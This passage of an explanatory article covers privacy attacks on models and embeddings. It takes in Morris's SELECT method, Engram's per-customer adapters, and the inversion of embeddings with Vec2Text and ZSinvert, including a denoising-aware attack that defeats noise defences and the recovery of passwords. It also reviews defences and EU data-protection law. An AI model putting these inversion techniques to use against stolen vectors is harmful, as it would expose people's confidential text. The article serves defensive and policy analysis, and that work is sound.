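In the main test, Morris and colleagues used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages to imitate a model that sorts news articles into four topics. A new model trained on those passages was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent for a random selection and 88 percent for the true data. The random selection does so well partly because its labels also come from the fine-tuned model. SELECT fell further short of the true data on other tasks, such as one with 14 categories, where it reached 60 percent and the true data 88 percent. They also tested a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents. There they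 measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. It was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with SELECT and 2.0 with the true data.

Data can be a good substitute for training without resembling the original documents. SELECT scored 1.07 on a measure of distance between the selected and true news data, and random selection scored 1.11. In a separate test, the distance fell to about 0.69 when the researchers replaced the whole selection with true examples. For the web documents, SELECT was hardly closer to the originals than random selection. The results are stronger evidence that a competitor could imitate a model than that a stranger could read its training data. The privacy risk is greater if the true data has already leaked into the public corpus. SELECT did better as the leaked share rose, and Morris and colleagues conclude that an attacker may be able to locate the real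 examples. They advise developers to be cautious about releasing weights.

Morris hopes to go much further than SELECT, which he described as a proof of concept for a longer project. He told Latent Space that his "dream" was a way of "translating model weights back into text datasets". He also said he would be extremely surprised if Google used private training methods or anonymized the data for Gemma, its family of open models. He thought Google simply trained on the data, knowing that nobody yet had the tools to decode the weights. He was guessing, and offered no evidence about how Google had prepared the data.

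### Engram's models of private knowledge

Morris's own company, Engram, puts private information into weights on purpose. It launched on June 23, 2026, with $98 million in funding. In its launch announcement, Engram (2026) describes a compact memory that each customer owns and that is unique to them. Microsoft is testing the models within Microsoft 365, and Engram is also working with Notion and with Harvey, whose customers include law firms.

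Two of Morris's cofounders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain Engram's design in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram trains a model for each team on the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents. Much of this training uses adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model. Some information stays outside the weights. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's research with Harvey combines learned memory with structured notes and document search.

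The capacity limit that protects an average web page offers much less protection here, because the private dataset is small. In *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, a talk given seven months before the launch, Morris (2025) uses the example of an adapter with 10 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 4.5 megabytes. According to Engram's announcement, a 70,000-word contract takes up about 400 kilobytes, so the adapter could hold about eleven of them. This estimate is rough because the 3.6 figure comes from whole models trained on random data, and it is not evidence that Engram's models have leaked anything.

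In the same talk, Morris described training a model on an annual report from 3M until it memorized the text. When his team asked for a poem about 3M, the model wrote one meaningless sentence and stopped. He therefore prefers to train on many generated questions and answers about a document. That should make the model more useful, but the answers are meant to contain the document's facts, so they are no less sensitive than the original.

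Giving each customer a separate model does reduce some risks. One customer's questions never run through weights trained on another's files. If the underlying model stays unchanged, deleting a customer's adapter removes everything that customer's files added. When an audience member asked about malicious training data, Morris distinguished harm within one user's model from contamination that spreads when a system pools information across users. He said he had not considered the question before and offered no defence.

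Keeping customers separate does not limit what employees within one company can learn. Document software can check an employee's permissions before opening a file, but an adapter mixes many files in one set of weights. An employee might get an answer based on a file they are not allowed to read, unless Engram trains separate adapters for different permissions or filters the answers. In its announcement, Engram gives no details about access within a customer's organization or how a customer could delete a single document.

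According to the published account of Morris's talk, precisely locating and deleting knowledge in weights is also an unsolved technical problem. When someone asked how a model should forget an old company policy, Morris had no established method, but he suggested leaving obsolete documents out of the training data. Engram could retrain an adapter without the document, but it would have to start from scratch.

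A stolen adapter would also give an attacker the kind of information that SELECT uses. Adapters record the change from the base model, which the attacker can download if it is open. It is an open question whether SELECT would work on adapters. Even if it did, it would only find similar public documents or originals that had already leaked, not reconstruct the private files.

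## His advice, the defences and the claim of anonymity

In 2023, Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings deserve the same protection as the text behind them, "technically and perhaps legally". Their claim of "a sort of equivalence" between the two overstates their results for long texts, but their advice doesn't depend on it. Even if an attacker recovers only a patient's name from a hospital note, that is a serious leak.

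The 2024 article in The Gradient brought the same concern to engineers and left open whether anyone could build embeddings that stay useful for search while hiding the underlying text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) give the fullest version of the advice in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. They equate giving an outside service the embeddings of confidential documents with giving it the documents. They advise owners to store embeddings only in databases they fully trust and to treat any leak of embeddings as a leak of the text.

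In his late-2025 talk, Morris raised the problem of sending embeddings to outside databases and gave two hosted ones, turbopuffer and Pinecone, as examples. The published account contains no mention of a breach at either. According to that account, embeddings do not protect privacy just because they look like numbers.

### What the advice asks of each party

Morris has published no detailed checklist. Most of the practical steps either follow from his view or come from other people.

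Morris advises a company that owns documents to decide whether it would trust the database host with the documents themselves. It follows that the access rules, retention periods and deletion requests that apply to a document should also apply to its embedding. Deletion is easy to get wrong, because a database may hide a deleted vector from searches without erasing it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes running Vec2Text on such vectors. The reconstructions scored about 0.21 out of 1 for word sequences shared with the original, so some of the wording was recovered. Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organization that keeps only embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds still retains text that an attacker could recover.

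In a January 2024 blog post about the paper by Morris and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that anyone who keeps embeddings of private data in a vector database must protect them as carefully as the original text. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, added vectors and embeddings to its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that poor access controls can expose sensitive embeddings, and that information can leak between customers who share a database. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, by the security company Cobalt, lists permission controls, checks on data sources and data classification as remedies.

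The *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* from Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch database, recommends document-level permissions and monitoring for unusual queries that could indicate an inversion attack. But once an intruder has copied the vectors, the operator can't detect the inversion by monitoring queries to the database, because Vec2Text sends its queries to the encoder, which another company may run.

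Model developers get narrower advice from Morris's papers, which tell them to withhold next-token probabilities and be cautious about releasing weights.

Morris told Latent Space that his group had talked to vector database companies after the 2023 paper, and that he thought some of them had changed their privacy policies, which he found "somewhat gratifying". He named no companies and gave no dates or policy wording, so his account isn't enough to link any particular policy to the research.

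### Adding noise

The cheapest defence is to blur each embedding a little. Morris and colleagues tested it on the encoder GTR by adding random noise to every number:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε,

where ε is drawn from a bell curve and λ sets the size of the noise. Search only needs similar documents to stay roughly close together, whereas Vec2Text relies on small differences between the target embedding and the embedding of its guess. The retrieval score below runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a search for placing relevant documents high in its first ten results. Vec2Text had ten correction rounds.

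| Noise level λ | Retrieval score | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost 2 percent of its quality, while BLEU fell to 13 percent of its original value. Ten times as much noise made search useless, so a company has to choose the level carefully.

Morris and colleagues presented this as a defence against naive attacks, because they had trained their inversion models only on clean embeddings. They also warned that an attacker who can't recover the wording of a medical note might still infer the area of medicine it concerns.

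### An independent check, and rounding

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published Vec2Text models and recovered 94 percent of the 32-token GTR texts exactly, slightly more than the original 92 percent. They could not confirm the 60.9 percent reported for short texts from OpenAI's ada-002, because the model trained for that length is not public. The released model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8 percent of them. An attacker therefore does much better with a model trained for the length of the stolen texts. Scores on unfamiliar collections were also often lower than originally reported, with a BLEU of 8.6 instead of 22.8 for long biomedical passages.

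Seputis and colleagues also tried the released model on passwords from a real leak. It recovered exactly 36 percent of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones. Passwords have little grammar to help a language model guess them, so the embeddings must have supplied much of the information.

The noise defence worked in their tests too, but they preferred 8-bit quantization, which rounds each number to one of 256 values and needs no tuning. Quantization hardly changed search quality. It reduced BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions.

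Rounding doesn't make the embedding too small to hold the text. At 8 bits per number, a GTR embedding still has

768 × 8 = 6,144 bits,

and a 32-token text needs at most 480. The rounding disrupts an attack that expects exact numbers. Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it could train on rounded embeddings and recover some of the lost detail.

### An attacker who expects the noise

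In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built the kind of attacker that the noise experiment had left out. They assume that the attacker can query the encoder but never sees a clean embedding, because the encoder adds noise to everything it returns. The attacker can submit one text ten times and estimate the noise level from how much the results vary. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the estimate is accurate to within about 1 percent.

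Knowing the noise level isn't enough to make Vec2Text work. At a level of 0.01, noise moves the target embedding by about 0.28. Each guess's embedding has its own noise, so it differs from the target by about √2 × 0.28, or 0.39, even when the guess is exactly right. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks and the correction model increasingly responds to the noise.

Wang and colleagues therefore train a network, h, to clean the embeddings first. Normally they would compare its output with the clean embedding, which the attacker doesn't have. A statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate provides a substitute that uses only the noisy vector y:

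‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

Here σ is the noise level, d is the number of values in the embedding, and div h(y) measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The first term keeps the output near the observed vector, and the second penalizes the network for copying the noise. On average the expression equals the squared distance to the clean embedding, so a network that minimizes it learns to remove noise without clean examples. The attack then cleans the target and the embedding of every guess before comparing them.

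On GTR embeddings with a noise level of 0.01, ordinary Vec2Text scored a BLEU of 13.5, or 19.2 after training on noisy embeddings. The new attack scored 48.8, compared with 62.5 for Vec2Text without any noise. Doubling the noise lowered the new attack's score only to 39.7. These scores are for short texts. On longer news articles the new attack scored 7.9, but Vec2Text scored only 10.2 even on clean embeddings. Noise low enough to leave search intact is therefore weak protection against an attacker who prepares for it.

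Zhang and colleagues had reported that ZSinvert, the zero-shot method that Jha and colleagues later used on the Enron emails, still works at this noise level. It uses a general-purpose language model to generate possible next words, keeps those that bring the text's embedding closest to the target, and then searches again for close paraphrases of the result. This takes 90 seconds per web passage on one graphics processor. However, Wang and colleagues recovered little exact wording with ZSinvert on noisy embeddings, with a BLEU of 1.3 and a score of 15 out of 100 for shared tokens. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since Zhang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker wants some confidential fact from a document and doesn't need its exact words.

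### Encryption that still permits search

Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on a disk, but a conventional database has to decrypt them before it can compare them with a query, so an intruder who controls the running server can read them. Several schemes are designed to let the server search without access to the real vectors.

The simplest defences are weak. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this because the multiplication changes only a vector's length, and an attacker can undo it by rescaling the vector to length 1.

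Another scheme applies a secret rotation to the embeddings, preserving all the similarities that search needs. In the *Ghost Vectors* experiment, rotation cut Vec2Text's score to 0.07. But the key was stored in the server's configuration, and when the researchers used it to reverse the rotation, the score returned to 0.21. A customer could keep the key elsewhere, but the mini-vec2vec results suggest that an attack may still be possible, because that method finds a rotation between two sets of embeddings without a key or matching pairs.

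More elaborate schemes hide some of these relationships. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes encrypting stored embeddings differently from queries. The server can still measure how close a query is to each document, but the distances between stored documents become meaningless, so an intruder who copies the database can't group similar documents. The scheme still reveals to the server which documents match each query, and leakage-abuse attacks exploit this kind of information. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) is about such attacks on encrypted vector search.

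Fully homomorphic encryption goes further, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an answer it cannot read. The arithmetic is slow, but *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) reduces the work by searching in stages, from coarse groups to fine ones, so that a query touches about 65,000 to 110,000 candidates out of 1.39 billion. The method is meant to protect the query, so a company that wants to hide its stored documents has to encrypt the stored vectors as well.

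The computing resources that cryptographic protection needs may be less of an obstacle than they used to be. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) compares four cryptographic schemes with unprotected search on the same hardware, and rejects the claim that such privacy takes too many resources to be practical. The most efficient scheme depends on which resource is measured. One of the four, for example, sent little data over the network but used a lot of memory.

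### When the text is stored beside the vector

IronCore Labs, a company that sells encryption for vector databases, notes that stored vectors often come with private metadata or even the original text. An intruder who can read those fields doesn't need Vec2Text, so Morris's research barely changes the damage from such a break-in. But it does affect the repair, because a company that encrypts the text and leaves the embeddings readable has fixed only part of the problem.

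In 2023 Morris and his colleagues considered a customer that keeps its text and sends the host only embeddings. Inversion matters most in that case, because the customer believes that withholding the text protects it. Inversion also matters when a company has deleted the text and kept the vectors. Neither Morris nor IronCore Labs says how many companies do either.

### The case for calling embeddings anonymous

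Some people in the industry have gone further and treated embeddings as harmless. In *"Embeddings Aren't Human Readable" And Other Nonsense*, Patrick Walsh recalls senior leaders at vector database companies telling him that embeddings were like hashes and meaningless except when compared with one another. (IronCore Labs published the article, so Walsh too has an interest in the answer.)

A hash is a short, fixed-length code computed from a piece of data. Cryptographers design hashes so that a tiny change in the input produces an unrelated code and nobody can work backwards from the code to the input. Comparing embeddings to hashes has some basis, because an embedding also has a fixed length and the encoder has no built-in reverse function. But an encoder gives similar texts similar embeddings, which helps an attacker improve a guess step by step.

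Walsh adds that an attacker may be able to guess the text instead of reconstructing it. Companies tend to announce earnings in stock phrases, so an attacker could embed "we missed expectations" and its alternatives and see which is closest to a stolen vector. Attackers recover weak passwords from hashes in a similar way, by hashing a dictionary and looking for matches.

The weakest argument that embeddings are anonymous is that people cannot read them. Walsh compares an embedding to an image file, which also looks like meaningless numbers until someone opens it with the right program. A better argument is that embeddings lose information, and Walsh accepts that they do. This loss protects long documents more than short ones, but the sensitive parts may remain.

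The strongest argument for anonymity is that embeddings are useless without the encoder, and Vec2Text does need it. Vec2vec weakens this argument, but only when the attacker has stolen a large collection of embeddings. A secret encoder is a real obstacle for an attacker with a few thousand vectors. It is a much weaker basis for a permanent promise of anonymity, because the vectors can still exist after the encoder stops being secret.

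### The European legal test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person and excludes anonymous information, so the narrower legal question is whether someone can be identified from the data. Under Recital 26, the answer depends on all the means that the data's holder or another person is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort.

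This test takes into account the time and hardware needed to invert an embedding, but not whether a person can read it. ZSinvert took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. The recovered text also has to relate to an identifiable person. The embedding of a pump manual isn't personal data however well it inverts, although it may still reveal a trade secret. An embedding stored next to a customer number, however, can relate to an identifiable person without any inversion.

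In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying the writers, the same comments can be personal data for the Board but not for the recipient. However, the Board's duty to inform the writers about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

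The case was about codes, so applying it to embeddings takes some inference. A company that keeps its customers' letters and sends a host only the embeddings can match every embedding to a letter and its writer, so for the company the embeddings are personal data. By the Court's reasoning, the company must also tell customers about the host. The host might argue that the embeddings are anonymous in its hands if it has only vectors and random document numbers and doesn't know the encoder. That argument is much weaker if the host knows which public encoder the company uses, because it could then run Vec2Text. The argument fails if the host stores names beside the vectors, or runs the encoder itself and so receives the letters.

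For model weights, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, and that users could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must judge this case by case.

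Morris's work on memorization is relevant to that judgement. A model can memorize rare examples in full, so a good average result would not show that the model is anonymous. The Board also said that a model designed to supply personal data from its training set cannot be anonymous. That would seem to include an adapter trained to answer questions about a company's named customers.

The definition of personal data is under dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the GDPR so that information would not be personal data for an organization that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if a potential later recipient has such means. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly urged lawmakers to reject the change, which needs the agreement of the European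 Parliament and the member states' governments. Under the proposed wording, a host that could readily invert its customers' embeddings and identify people from the text would still hold personal data. A host without that ability would have a stronger claim that the GDPR does not apply to it, even though a thief with better tools might be able to read the same vectors.
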